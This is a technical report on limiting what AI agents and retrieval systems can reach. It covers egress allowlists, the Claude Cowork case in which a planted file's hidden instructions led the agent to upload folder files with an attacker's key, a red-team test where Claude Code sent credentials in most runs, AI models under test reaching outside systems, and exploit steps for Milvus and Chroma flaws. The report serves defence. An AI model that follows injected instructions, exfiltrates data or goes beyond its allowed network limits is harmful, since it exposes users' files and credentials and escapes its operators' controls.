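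None of these rules can distinguish two requests to the same host. Without decryption, AWS's firewall can filter encrypted traffic only by domain, according to *URL and Domain Category Filtering*. To read the full request, a proxy presents its own certificate to the program, decrypts the request, checks it and opens a second encrypted connection to the real provider. The operator has to set up each program to accept the proxy's certificate. Decryption also makes false hostnames easier to catch, because AWS's firewall then drops any connection whose stated hostname is missing or doesn't match the server's certificate, according to *Considerations when working with TLS inspection configurations*.

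Microsoft's *Control egress*, a manual for its cloud sandboxes (isolated environments for running code), describes finer rules that can match a host, a path and a method. An operator could therefore allow the function that answers prompts and refuse the one that stores files. The manual lists three levels of inspection and recommends the lowest that supports the operator's rules. An allowlist needs "Full", because "Partial" doesn't support deny rules and "None" bypasses the policy altogether.

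A decrypting proxy handles every prompt and key in plain text, which makes it another target, like the gateway. It can also break software that accepts only the original certificate. Microsoft's *Hosted agents in your own virtual network* describes teams whose agent management page timed out behind a decrypting firewall. They had registered the firewall's certificate with Microsoft's platform, but the registration doesn't cover the platform's own sign-in traffic. Operators probably have to exempt that traffic from decryption and filter it by hostname.

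### What private endpoints add

Microsoft describes a private endpoint as a link between a company's virtual network and a cloud service, with no public address at either end. In Azure, it normally leads to one resource, such as the company's own storage account. An intruder can't use it to reach someone else's storage account, whereas a hostname rule with a wildcard might allow that.

The manufacturer could use one for its outside provider only if the provider's models were available as a service in the manufacturer's cloud. Otherwise the gateway would still need a route to the internet.

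Private endpoints also depend on DNS. The service's usual hostname must resolve to the private address, and Azure keeps that record in a private DNS zone that only linked networks can use. If the link is missing, programs may get the public address instead. The connection then fails, or goes over the internet if the firewall allows it. Microsoft recommends looking up the hostname from inside the network and checking that it resolves to the company's own endpoint, not just any private address.

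Adding a private route doesn't close the public one, so the operator still has to deny other outbound traffic. Microsoft's *Set up private networking for Foundry Agent Service* describes a set-up with no public egress by default, for companies that bring their own network. Microsoft also offers a managed network, in which the operator chooses how strictly to isolate the agents.

### An invoice agent on Microsoft Foundry

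Microsoft Foundry is a platform for building and running AI agents, programs in which a model decides which tools to call. *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) introduces outbound rules for agents that run in containers on the platform. Its example is an invoice agent that looks up vendors and checks payment records. The agent needs to reach two services, but an invoice might contain an unfamiliar upload link, or a new software library might contact an unexpected address.

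Developers often check destinations inside the function that an agent uses to make web requests. Imam points out that such a check covers only requests that go through that function. Foundry attaches the list to the agent as a whole instead. Imam's policy comes down to four lines:

```
network mode      Audit
default action    Deny
allow             finance.contoso.example
allow             vendors.contoso.example
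```

Both entries are exact hostnames, so a reviewer doesn't have to work out what a wildcard might include. In audit mode, the operator runs the agent in a test environment and observes its calls without blocking them. This shows which legitimate destinations are missing from the list. The operator then changes the mode to "Enforced" and tests one call that should succeed and one that should fail.

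Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to external MCP* uses a similar order, creating the policies first and enforcing them afterwards. This avoids breaking an agent on the first day, but the list doesn't protect the agent until someone changes the mode. Someone reading the policy file quickly could think the agent was already locked down and forget that step, because the file sets the default action to "Deny" and contains the word "Blocking" in a separate setting that appears to govern the screening of prompts and answers.

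The operator also has to attach the policy to the agent. Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent*, which covers the same type of policy, says to identify the policy by its full resource ID. An agent whose definition leaves out the policy setting runs without a policy. If the setting is there but names no policy, the platform applies a default one, which wouldn't contain the company's two hostnames. The operator can catch both mistakes by requesting the agent's definition and checking which policy it names. In November, Microsoft described how administrators can check agents' outbound settings centrally through Azure Policy, its tool for enforcing company-wide rules.

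Testing needs both calls because a refused call alone could mean that the agent has no working network connection, and a successful call alone doesn't show whether other destinations are blocked. Imam tells readers to use hosts they own. The operator can then check the receiving server's log to confirm that nothing arrived from the refused call.

Microsoft's sandbox manual recommends a similar pair of calls but treats any response other than success as a possible sign of a block. That standard is too loose, because a request that gets through can still receive an error from the outside server. The sandbox's audit log is better evidence because it records whether the policy allowed or denied each request.

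The agent has other destinations besides the two hostnames. Foundry separately allows the connections that the platform itself needs, and Imam warns that a deny default doesn't block every connection. In private networks, tool calls leave through a separate proxy for each project, so a test from the agent's own code doesn't cover them. Operators should test that route too and find out which platform addresses stay open.

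In September the feature was a preview with no service guarantee, and Microsoft said not to use it in production. A company with an agent in production would therefore also have needed an ordinary firewall.

### How files left Claude Cowork

The platform's own connections were the weak point in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. Cowork reads and changes files in a folder the user chooses. It runs code in a virtual machine that can access that folder and very little else on the computer, and the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine. A proxy checks the virtual machine's outgoing connections against an allowlist, which included api.anthropic.com because Cowork can't work without it.

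Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw that an outside party reported. The attack used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model will read. A file placed in the folder contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account through Anthropic's file storage function. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only that the destination was on the list of approved destinations.

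The key, which identified the account, was the reliable difference between this request and a legitimate one. The address, hostname and certificate were all genuine, so stricter checks on the destination would not have helped. A path rule could have blocked the upload function, but only if Cowork did not need it.

Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine. This proxy decrypts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests with the token issued for that session. If hidden instructions now persuade Claude to upload a file, the file goes to the user's own account, where the attacker can't collect it without some other form of access. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch an outside address, which might have provided another way to send data out.

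Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. An attacker's key is valid, and uploading a file with it is normal customer activity. The drawback is that the check runs close to the code it restricts, so a proxy there probably wouldn't survive an agent taking full control of the virtual machine. Anthropic says that two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would survive this.

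The proxy that Anthropic had written failed, but the virtual machine and the other widely used isolation software in its products did not. The replacement proxy is also custom software, so it warrants the same suspicion. Isolation also prevented business customers' security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

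The purchasing assistant's gateway already does part of this job by attaching the company's key to each prompt. But an intruder who controls the gateway could use a different key to send contract clauses to the approved provider. Preventing this requires a check on a separate machine between the gateway and the internet.

### Registries, code hosts and cloud wildcards

Anthropic now regards an allowlist entry as a "capability grant". The entry opens every function at that destination to any account that can log in there. Microsoft's *Introducing Agent Grid*, which announces a product for controlling agents' network traffic, also warns that an approved domain may host functions an agent should not use. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) shows how the problem affects entries that many companies consider harmless.

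| Allowlist entry | Why companies add it | What else it permits |
|---|---|---|
| registry.npmjs.org | To install JavaScript packages | Publishing stolen data as a package from a free account |
| github.com | To fetch code | Uploading data to a public repository, or fetching an attacker's instructions |
| docs.google.com | To read company documents | Submitting data to an attacker's form |
| *.blob.core.windows.net | To reach one Azure storage account | Sending data to any Azure customer's storage account |

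The wildcard is the easiest to fix. Each Azure storage account has its own hostname, so the company can list the exact name of the one it uses, as PromptArmor advises, or set up a private endpoint. Exact names don't solve the problem at GitHub or npm, where all customers share a hostname.

For packages, a company can run an internal mirror, a copy of the registry that agents and build servers can read but not publish to. Only the mirror then needs to reach the public registry. The mirror could also enforce the one-day wait that would have avoided LiteLLM's poisoned releases.

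Code hosts are harder to restrict, but a decrypting proxy can limit requests to the paths of the company's own repositories. Limiting requests to GET is less useful, partly because Git uses POST even to fetch code, and partly because a program can send data out in the URL of a GET request. PromptArmor warns that an attacker's Google form can receive answers this way. A method rule therefore has to be combined with a path rule, and the path should belong to the company.

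Microsoft's sandbox manual uses *.github.com as its example of a small allowlist. A company that copied this example would let the sandbox reach every public repository on GitHub.

### Why the model can't be the last check

Even a well-trained model can fail to refuse a suspicious request. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The team ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

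The result concerns one prompt, so it isn't a general failure rate. Claude resists malicious instructions much better when they come from someone other than the user. On a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since replaced, succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6 percent after 100 adaptive attempts. In the February exercise, the instructions came from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

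Asking the user to approve each action is not much safer. Claude Code users accepted about 93 percent of permission requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as they saw more requests. In this case the user had started the task and would probably have approved the step.

A network rule that blocked unapproved destinations would have stopped the theft however convincing the prompt was. A file-access rule could also have kept Claude from reading the credentials. But the network rule works only if the attacker picks an unapproved destination. If the prompt had told Claude to use an approved service with the attacker's own key, as in the Cowork case, the company would have needed to check which account the key belonged to.

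*Five Questions, Five Drills* (Wiggers, 2026) describes a small test on Foundry that separates the model's choice from the enforced rule. The agent's model declined a request to open a salary file. Wiggers then tried to read the file directly with the agent's identity, and the storage service denied access. Only the storage service's denial counts as a control, because a different prompt might have changed the model's answer but could not have changed the storage permissions.

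The network itself also needs testing. In 2026, AI models under test went beyond their intended limits because misconfigured networks let them reach real outside systems. Microsoft cites this problem as a reason for overlapping controls.

### A specimen outbound rule

For the purchasing assistant, a rule that takes account of these cases could look like this:

```
source         AI gateway, identified by its certificate
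destination    api.provider.example, port 443, no wildcard
account        only the company's own provider key
method         POST, and only to the path that answers prompts
size limit     50 KB per request, 20 MB per day
owner          head of purchasing systems
expiry         30 June 2027, unless the owner renews it
otherwise      refuse, log and alert the owner
```

The account and method lines require a decrypting proxy. To control the account, the proxy could use header settings like those in Microsoft's sandbox manual to overwrite the key in every outgoing request with the company's own. A stolen document would then arrive in the company's account. Rejecting the wrong key, as Anthropic's proxy does, is better for detection because an unknown key is a strong sign of an intruder.

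Fifty kilobytes is about 8,000 words of plain English, enough for a question, some conversation history and a few contract clauses. The daily limit matters because an intruder can split a document over many requests. But 20 megabytes of text can still hold many contracts, so size limits protect documents less well than they protect large files such as model weights.

Wiggers limited model use by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. The test gateway allowed each task 25,000 tokens an hour and each agent 10,000 a minute. The agent's own software supplied the task number, so a compromised agent could get a new hourly allowance by inventing another number. The limit per agent was harder to evade because the gateway took the agent's identity from its verified credential.

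The rule's owner can say whether the company still needs the connection. Without an expiry date, the rule may outlast the contract with the provider, and nobody will want to delete it for fear of breaking something. Missing the expiry date can cause an outage, so the owner needs a reminder a few weeks ahead.

Withdrawing an agent's access to storage is too slow for an emergency. When Wiggers did this, the agent could still read files for 60 seconds, and according to Microsoft's documentation such changes can take up to 10 minutes. Wiggers' gateway also checked every request to the model against a list of disabled agents. The proxy that enforces the specimen rule could check a similar list.

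Four calls from the gateway would test the rule.

| Test call | Expected result |
|---|---|
| A prompt to the provider with the company's key | Allowed |
| The same prompt with a key from a separate test account | Refused and logged |
| A file upload to the provider with the company's key | Refused and logged |
| A request to another host that the company owns | Refused and logged |

Cowork's original proxy would have passed Imam's test, which tries one approved and one unapproved destination. A call using another account's key would have exposed the flaw.

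## Exposed vector databases and what embeddings reveal: Chroma and Milvus

Outbound rules do little to protect a vector database that answers anyone who connects, because the data leaves in its replies. The purchasing assistant's database should accept connections only from the application and the ingestion job. Many real deployments are easier to reach. In 2026, researchers disclosed flaws in two popular vector databases, Milvus and Chroma, that let callers bypass authentication.

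### What a record contains

For each passage in the document archive, the vector database keeps a record like this invented one:

```
id          supplier-0417-clause-12
embedding   0.021, -0.114, 0.067, ...   (768 numbers)
text        "For each full week of delay, the supplier shall pay ..."
metadata    file: supplier-0417.pdf, department: purchasing
```

Most operators store the text in the same record as its embedding because the language model takes text as input. Metadata lets the application limit a search to one department or file, and permissions on individual documents usually depend on it too. In the example on PyPI's *Chroma*, the database's page in the Python package index, the developer supplies the text, an ID and metadata that labels the source, and Chroma computes the embedding.

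At four bytes per number, this embedding is about 3 kilobytes, more than twice the size of a 200-word passage. A thief who wants the contracts would therefore copy the text and could ignore the embeddings.

### What researchers found in open databases

Orca Security, a cloud security company, searched the internet for vector databases that required no login. It found medical records, national ID numbers, facial recognition data, cloud keys and passwords in plain text in databases running Weaviate, Milvus, Chroma and similar products. One database held a company's support tickets, in which customers had sent staff their passwords for troubleshooting. Orca's researchers used those passwords to log in to the customers' accounts on other platforms.

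An ordinary ticket database would contain the same passwords, but an intruder searching it would have to guess how people had worded their messages. In a vector database, a query about login details can also find messages that never use those words. Orca attributes the exposure mainly to default settings. Many of these products began as tools for quick experiments and come with authentication switched off.

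LeakIX, which scans the internet for exposed systems, found an open Qdrant database containing more than a hundred pages of internal documents about uranium mining. According to LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026*, the company runs 211 detection programs across all IPv4 addresses. Its database detection programs connect and send a query instead of only checking for an open port.

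Neither company says how many open vector databases it found, so their examples show how sensitive the contents can be but not how common the problem is. Both companies also sell services that detect exposed databases.

### The management port in Milvus

Milvus databases could be exposed even with authentication turned on. Programs store and search data through Milvus's main ports, where the operator can require a login. Milvus also opens a management port, 9091, which monitoring tools use to check the database's health and workload. CVE-2026-26190 arose because this port also gave access to the data functions without a login.

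Anyone who could connect to Milvus's port 9091 could read, add or delete records, create user accounts and change passwords. OSV's copy of the Milvus advisory, *GHSA-7ppg-37fh-vcr6* (2026), gives a CVSS score of 9.8. It also describes a debugging page on the same port that required a token, but the default was easy to guess. A caller with the token could obtain the keys to Milvus's file storage, shut down part of the database and possibly run code on the server.

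The developers fixed both problems in versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10. The advisory, published on 11 February 2026, says that a "significant number" of Milvus servers are visible from the internet and concludes that attackers can exploit the flaw in production systems. That is probably true, but the advisory gives no count and no evidence of an actual attack.

An operator could easily leave this port open by accident. A Kubernetes rule that lets the application connect to Milvus but doesn't name a port also allows connections to port 9091. If a monitoring server uses that port, the rule should allow only that server to reach it. On an unfixed version, even the monitoring server could read every contract.

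### A hostile model that runs before the login check

Chroma's flaw, CVE-2026-45829, lets an attacker run commands on the database server. Tonglet (2026) reported it for the security company HiddenLayer in *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* and traced it to two mistakes.

Chroma groups records into collections, and whoever creates a collection can choose its embedding model. The first mistake is that Chroma's Python server accepts any model on Hugging Face, a public site where anyone can publish one. Some models include their own code, which the caller can tell the server to run. Hostile model files endanger any program that loads them, and Chroma's server lets a stranger choose which file it loads.

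The second mistake is the order in which the server works:

1. A caller asks to create a collection and names an embedding model.
2. The server downloads the model and runs the code that comes with it.
3. The server checks whether the caller has logged in.
4. The server rejects the request and returns an error.

By the time the request looks like a failure from outside, the attacker's code is already running, with access to the server's keys and all the data on its disk.

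Chroma had not released a fix by late October 2026, when PyPI listed version 1.5.9 as the newest. According to pepy.tech's *chromadb*, that version dates from 5 May, before Tonglet's report of 18 May. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45829* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum score of 10 and lists every version from 1.0.0 to 1.5.9 as affected. Hadrian, another security company, checked the code of 1.5.9 and found that the server still loads the model before it checks the login.

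HiddenLayer first wrote to Chroma's developers about the flaw on 17 February and tried three more times before publishing, but got no response. According to SecurityWeek's *Unpatched ChromaDB Vulnerability Can Lead to Server Takeover*, an independent researcher says they reported the flaw as early as November 2025 and also got no response.

Tonglet used Shodan to find Chroma servers on the internet, and 73 percent of them ran version 1.0.0 or later. The share that an attacker could take over is probably much lower, because Chroma also has a server written in Rust that doesn't have this flaw, and the project's container images have used it since version 1.0.0. Tonglet's figure doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of server, and the report doesn't give the total number counted.

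Tonglet recommends the Rust server as the safer choice, but in June HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026) disclosed a different flaw, CVE-2026-8828, in both the Rust and Python servers. They look up a collection by its ID without checking who owns it, so a logged-in user who knows the ID can read, change or delete the contents of another tenant's collection. The IDs are hard to guess, but they appear in request URLs and so may end up in logs.

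The Rust server is still the better choice for the manufacturer, because the manufacturer has only one tenant and a flaw that requires a login is less serious than one that doesn't. A company that keeps several customers' data on one Chroma server has no safe version to move to. HiddenLayer says the faulty lookup is also in the code behind Chroma's own cloud service, but its advisory doesn't describe a test on that service.

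### Where each control would have broken the attack

| Control | Milvus, port 9091 | Chroma, Python server |
|---|---|---|
| Closed ports | Stops everyone except permitted machines, if the rule covers 9091 | Stops everyone except permitted machines |
| The database's own authentication | No effect on the data functions | No effect, because the check comes too late |
| Authentication at a proxy in front | Stops outsiders, if no route to 9091 avoids the proxy | Stops outsiders |
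| Blocked egress | No effect on stolen data in replies | Stops the download from Hugging Face |
| Installing the fix | Stops the attack | No fix as of late October 2026 |

Closing the ports is the only control in the table that works against both flaws without extra software or an update. It fails if an intruder controls a machine that is allowed to connect. For example, an intruder in the purchasing assistant's application can already search the archive, and could use the Chroma flaw to take over the database server and change or delete everything on it.

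Blocking outbound traffic would have stopped the Chroma attack at the second step. Hadrian points out that a request can also name a model on the server's own disk, so blocking downloads isn't a complete defence. The attacker would first have to get a malicious model onto that disk, which is much harder than publishing one online.

The purchasing assistant's database is not allowed to open outgoing connections, and it doesn't need to download models because a separate service computes the embeddings. That rule would have blocked the published form of the attack even months before anyone reported the flaw.

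### Turning embeddings back into text

An operator could keep the passages in a separate, better protected store and put only embeddings and reference numbers in the vector database. A thief who copied the database would then have no text. Whether this protects the contracts depends on how much of their text the thief can reconstruct from the embeddings, which is called inversion.

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) describes the best-known method for recovering text from embeddings. A trained model guesses the text from its embedding. The method then embeds the guess, compares the result with the stolen embedding, and uses the difference to improve the guess, repeating these steps many times. It recovered 92 percent of 32-token texts (roughly two dozen words) word for word, and it also recovered patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes.

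The attack required the attacker to know which embedding model had produced the vectors, be able to run it many times, and train a separate inversion model for it. Exact recovery was much rarer for longer texts. Adding a little random noise to the stored embeddings made the attack far less accurate with little harm to search, although an attacker who trained on noisy embeddings might do better.

Two papers from 2025 relaxed these conditions. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, removed the need to train an inversion model for each embedding model. Their method recovers the key information in a text more reliably than its exact words. Jha and colleagues, in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, went further and assumed a thief who has only the vectors and can't run the model that made them. Because different models arrange meanings in similar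 ways, Jha's team could translate the vectors into those of a model they did have. For some pairs of models, this let them extract some information from as many as 80 percent of a set of company emails.

This translation requires a large collection of vectors, which a stolen vector database provides. Passages in a retrieval system usually run to a few hundred words, so a thief would be unlikely to recover a contract clause word for word. But learning which supplier the clause concerns and that it penalizes late delivery could still be damaging. Embeddings of confidential documents therefore need the same protection as the documents.

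### Encrypting or transforming the embeddings

Ordinary disk encryption protects embeddings on a stolen disk but not in a running database, which has to decrypt them to compare them. Researchers have proposed many other protections, but far fewer are mature, according to *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems.

Some defenses transform the embeddings with a secret key in a way that still allows searching. For example, a trusted server can apply the same secret rotation to every embedding. Rotation preserves the distances between embeddings, so a search still finds the nearest ones if the server also rotates the query's embedding. A company can then use a vector database run by an outside provider without giving that provider the original embeddings.

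Some designs also use this to enforce permissions. Each access policy, such as "purchasing staff only", gets its own key, so embeddings under different policies no longer match. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) examines two such designs, a combination of the two, and DCPE, a related form of encryption that hides embeddings while roughly preserving which ones are closest to each other.

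One design attaches an anchor to each embedding, a block of extra numbers that is the same for every document under one policy. Different policies' anchors are at right angles to each other, so they add nothing to each other's scores. If the anchor has length M, the scores work out as follows:

```
document under the same policy:    similarity of the texts + M²
document under another policy:     similarity of the texts, after any rotation
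```

Similarity lies between −1 and 1, so a permitted document scores at least M² − 1 and a forbidden one at most 1. If M² is greater than 2, every permitted document ranks above every forbidden one, regardless of their content. The database also divides all the scores by the same number, which doesn't change their order.

Nouyep and colleagues tested this on 3,600 medical documents under nine policies. Without protection, every one of 360 queries returned at least one forbidden document, and about 86 percent of the passages returned were forbidden. With any of the protections, no query returned a forbidden document. An ordinary filter that removed forbidden documents before the search found the permitted ones just as well as a transformation did, so the main reason to use a transformation is distrust of the database's operator.

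However, the anchor only guarantees that permitted documents rank ahead of forbidden ones. If a policy covers three documents and the search returns ten, the other seven results will be forbidden documents unless the trusted server removes them. The test couldn't show this problem because each policy covered 400 documents and each search returned only ten.

The protections did much worse at hiding the embeddings. Nouyep and colleagues gave an attacker original embeddings paired with their protected versions, and measured how many pairs the attacker needed to work out the transformation. They counted an attack as successful if its search results agreed with the genuine ones at least 80 percent of the time. The ranges below cover three embedding models, which produce 384, 768 and 1,024 numbers per text.

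| Protection | Pairs needed to recover the originals | Pairs needed to forge a query |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | Not applicable |
| Trans-RAG (secret rotation for each policy, with noise) | 300 to 400 | 500 to 1,800 |
| Anchors with one shared rotation | 200 to 300 | 200 to 300 |
| DCPE | 300 to 400 | 500 to 1,200 |
| Trans-RAG and anchors combined | 200 to 400 | 500 to 1,800 |

In the first row, the attack needs about 300 pairs even though the embeddings are unprotected, because it works without assumptions about the transformation and has to infer from the pairs that there isn't one. The protections therefore added almost nothing to the number of pairs needed, and combining two of them didn't help. Noise made the recovered embeddings less exact but didn't raise that number by much. Nouyep and colleagues tested in steps of 100 pairs at the low end, so a difference between 200 and 300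 means little.

Longer embeddings didn't protect the originals either, because real texts use only part of the available space. In the largest model, 291 directions accounted for 90 percent of the variation in its 1,024-number embeddings. Forging a query is harder because the attacker needs a more accurate copy of the secret transformation. The design with a shared rotation loses this advantage because any user can learn the rotation from documents they are allowed to see, and then needs only one pair from the forbidden policy.

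The protected embeddings also revealed which documents belonged together. A program that grouped them by similarity, without any pairs or keys, recovered the division into nine policies almost perfectly. It could not do this with unprotected embeddings. A curious database provider could therefore see how many passages a company keeps under each policy, but not the policies' names.

How much these results matter depends on how an attacker would get the pairs of original and stored vectors. Nouyep and colleagues assume that a user colludes with the database provider. A thief with a copy of the database might get the pairs without a colluding user. If the embedding model is public, anyone can compute the original embedding of a known text, and a company's archive may contain hundreds of known passages, such as published standard terms. The thief would still have to match each passage to its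 stored vector, and then invert the recovered embeddings to get text.

Changing the keys regularly would limit how many vectors one set of pairs can unlock. Forgery also requires sending a query straight to the database, so a network rule that admits only the trusted server would block it, provided the database's operator enforces the rule. These measures don't help if the same record holds the passage in readable form. For a company that runs its own database, a filter and strict network rules are simpler and more effective. Transformed embeddings make more sense with an outside provider, but the company must then encrypt the text separately.

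### Separate roles for reading, writing and administration

Besides read access for the application and write access for the ingestion job, a vector store needs a separate administrator role.

| Role | Who has it | What it allows | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Application | Searching the collections it needs | Copy the archive through many searches |
| Write | Ingestion job | Adding, replacing and deleting passages | Plant false clauses or erase real ones |
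| Administrator | Named staff | Creating collections, choosing embedding models, managing users | Anything |

The write role is dangerous because the language model treats stored passages as facts about the company's contracts. A thief with that role could add a false clause under which the supplier owes nothing for late delivery, or a passage containing hidden instructions for the model. The company should keep backups that the ingestion job can't change.

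HiddenLayer's *Post-Authentication RCE via update_collection* (2026) explains that a Chroma user with permission to update a collection can also change its embedding model, and so make the Python server run a malicious one. Moving the login check to the right place would not fix this flaw, CVE-2026-45833, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3814* (2026), a record from September, lists no fixed version. Only administrators should therefore have permission to update collections, and the ingestion job should be able to change only the records inside a collection.

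Chroma's Python server also can't use roles to separate tenants' data. According to HiddenLayer's *RBAC Authorization Bypass* (2026), its only built-in role system checks whether a user may read data, but not which tenant the data belongs to, so a user with permission to read one customer's records can read every customer's. A comment in the code mentions this limit, but all the official examples use that role system.

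A company could write its own role system, but Chroma's older interface would undermine it. HiddenLayer's *V1 API Tenant Isolation Bypass via Null Tenant/Database Context* (2026) reports that this interface never passes the role system the tenant a request concerns, and that the operator can't turn the interface off. The safest arrangement is a separate Chroma server for each tenant, with network rules that let only that tenant's application connect. A proxy in front of each server can block all requests to the older interface and allow only searches from the application.

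Operators can test the roles with a few calls that should fail. They can use the application's credential to add a passage and the ingestion job's credential to change a collection's settings. If several tenants share a server, operators should also use one tenant's credential to request another's collection by its ID. They should repeat each call on every port and through every version of the interface, and try once with no credential.

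## Enforcing each user's permissions in a shared vector store: the OGX experiment

The read role lets the purchasing assistant's application search the whole archive. That suits a buyer who asks about a supplier's contract, but the same application may also serve engineers who have no right to see contract terms. The vector database receives only the application's credential and the question's embedding, so it returns the same passages to a buyer and an engineer who ask the same question.

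Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the relevance-authorisation gap. Search ranks passages by how well they match the question, and none of the usual measures of a match depends on who is asking. A confidential passage from another department can therefore come first simply because it is the best answer. Arceo and Narsing add a second condition to the search:

```
return document d to user u for question q only if
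    relevance(q, d) is above the threshold
    and policy(u, d) = permit
```

The two work at Red Hat and tested the idea in OGX (formerly Llama Stack), an open-source server that offers models, search and tools through one interface.

### Ownership tags, a gate and a shared model

OGX enforces the condition in three layers. The first layer tags each document with its tenant's attributes at ingestion, and every passage cut from the document inherits the tags. The second layer, which Arceo and Narsing call gating, checks at retrieval whether the user may search the store, then checks each passage that the search returns. The third layer is the model, which all tenants share, so ten tenants that use two models need two model servers instead of twenty.

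The gate uses attribute-based access control, which compares the user's attributes, such as roles, teams and projects, with those on the resource. By default, users can read only resources that they own or that match their attributes.

The permission check has to come before the application builds the prompt, because a model may repeat anything in its prompt. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 135 works in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and concluded that neither prompt injection detection nor training the model to behave well can alone prevent the extraction of private documents. Refusing early also saves the cost of a model call.

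Security also depends on which machine runs the check. Many agent frameworks run the loop of model calls and tool calls in the client's program, where a tampered client could skip the gated search and call an ungated one. OGX can run the whole loop on the server, so the client decides what to ask but can't change how the search works. The purchasing assistant's application already runs on the company's server, and network rules block employees' computers from connecting to the database.

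### Four assumptions

Arceo and Narsing guarantee zero leakage through retrieval only if four assumptions hold.

| Assumption | What follows if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| The login service links each caller to the right tenant | The caller reads another tenant's documents, and every later check passes |
| Ownership tags are correct at ingestion and never change | The wrong people can find a document, or the right people can't |
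| The model may leak anything in its prompt | Nothing worse, because this already assumes the worst |
| The database applies the filters it receives | The search returns forbidden passages |

The pessimistic assumption about the model covers only what is in its prompt. If a company fine-tuned the shared model on every tenant's documents, the model could reveal them without any search, and the gate would not prevent it. Giving each tenant its own model would, but the company would lose the saving from sharing one.

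Spring's *CVE-2026-22729* (2026) describes a flaw in the filters of Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications in Java. Applications used these filters to keep tenants apart, but the framework copied users' input into them without neutralising special characters. A logged-in user could add an "or" to the condition and receive documents that the original filter excluded. Versions 1.0.4 and 1.1.3 fixed the flaw. Tenable's *Spring AI SQL Injection in PgVectorStore and friends* reports a similar mistake in three of the framework's database connectors, which also let an attacker delete other tenants' records.

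OGX would probably have caught the forbidden reads. It checks passages after the search even when the database has already filtered them, but this check can't undo a deletion.

The guarantee also depends on the server itself. Arceo and Narsing exclude a compromised server, a malicious administrator and indirect clues such as response times. The first exclusion matters because, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-85666* (2026), a caller could make the server in OGX versions up to 1.3.1 connect to any internal address, including the metadata service, and the default starter configuration required no login. An attacker might use that to bypass the gate and reach the systems behind it.

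An access check also protects only the routes that use it. Aikido (2025), a security company, found that versions 0.3.0 to 0.3.3 of Llama Stack skipped role checks on some routes, so users could find or query models that their roles didn't allow. That flaw affected models, but a route to the vector store without a check would expose documents in the same way.

### The six experiments

The test store held 300 invented documents, 100 each for finance, engineering and legal, with some overlap in their topics. Arceo and Narsing ran it in four configurations, with and without gating and with the agent's loop on the client or on the server. They used a simple stand-in for the login service, so the experiments didn't test the first assumption.

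| Experiment | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 300 probes per configuration, each seeking another department's documents | Ungated: 98 to 100% of probes returned a forbidden passage. Gated: none |
| Prompt injection | 90 hostile prompts per configuration | Ungated: 62 to 80% returned a forbidden passage. Gated: none |
| Delay | Timing of the search and of the whole answer | Gating added about 19 milliseconds |
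| Throughput | Up to 25 requests at once | Client: 5.4 answers a second ungated, 4.2 gated. Server: 2.2 ungated, 2.6 gated |
| Search quality | Artificial embeddings, nearly identical across tenants | Ungated: 52% of queries leaked. Gated: the first relevant passage always ranked first |
| Growth | 100 to 50,000 passages, filtered after the search | Recall fell from 1.000 to 0.002 |

Leakage was nearly total without gating because every probe asked for another department's documents and nothing blocked access. The rate therefore doesn't estimate how often ordinary questions leak. The absence of leakage with gating also follows from the design, so the experiment mainly confirms that OGX applied its rule on the routes tested.

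Prompt injection made leakage less likely. The ungated store returned forbidden passages to 80 percent of hostile prompts when the loop ran on the client and 62 percent when it ran on the server, compared with almost all the plain probes. A vector search doesn't follow instructions, and phrases such as "ignore your rules" probably made the query a poorer match for the documents. The gate blocked all 90 hostile prompts because its decision depends on the user's identity, not the prompt's wording.

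Of the 19 milliseconds that gating added, checking the login took about 14, finding the right store about 5 and evaluating the policy less than 1. Users wouldn't notice this, since the outside model took several seconds to answer. Running the loop on the server added about 3 seconds per answer. Arceo and Narsing conclude that gating doesn't reduce throughput, but in the busiest client-side test the gated system handled 22 percent fewer requests. In the server-side test it handled more, so the difference may be noise from the outside model's varying response times.

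The rank of the first relevant passage is better evidence of retrieval quality than precision, the share of returned passages that are relevant. That rank improved equally with gating and with a separate index for each tenant. Precision rose from 0.200 to 0.433 with gating, which Arceo and Narsing present as a 2.2-fold improvement, but was only 0.200 with separate indexes, which also exclude every forbidden passage. This is probably because each question had only one relevant passage, and a separate index returned five passages while the gate removed forbidden ones and left a shorter list.

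### Filtering after, during and before the search

In the growth experiment, the main drawback of a shared store was that searches missed most of the nearest passages a user was permitted to see. To return five passages, the system fetched 25 and discarded the forbidden ones. With 1,000 passages in the store, recall (the share of the nearest permitted passages that a search finds) had already fallen to 0.100.

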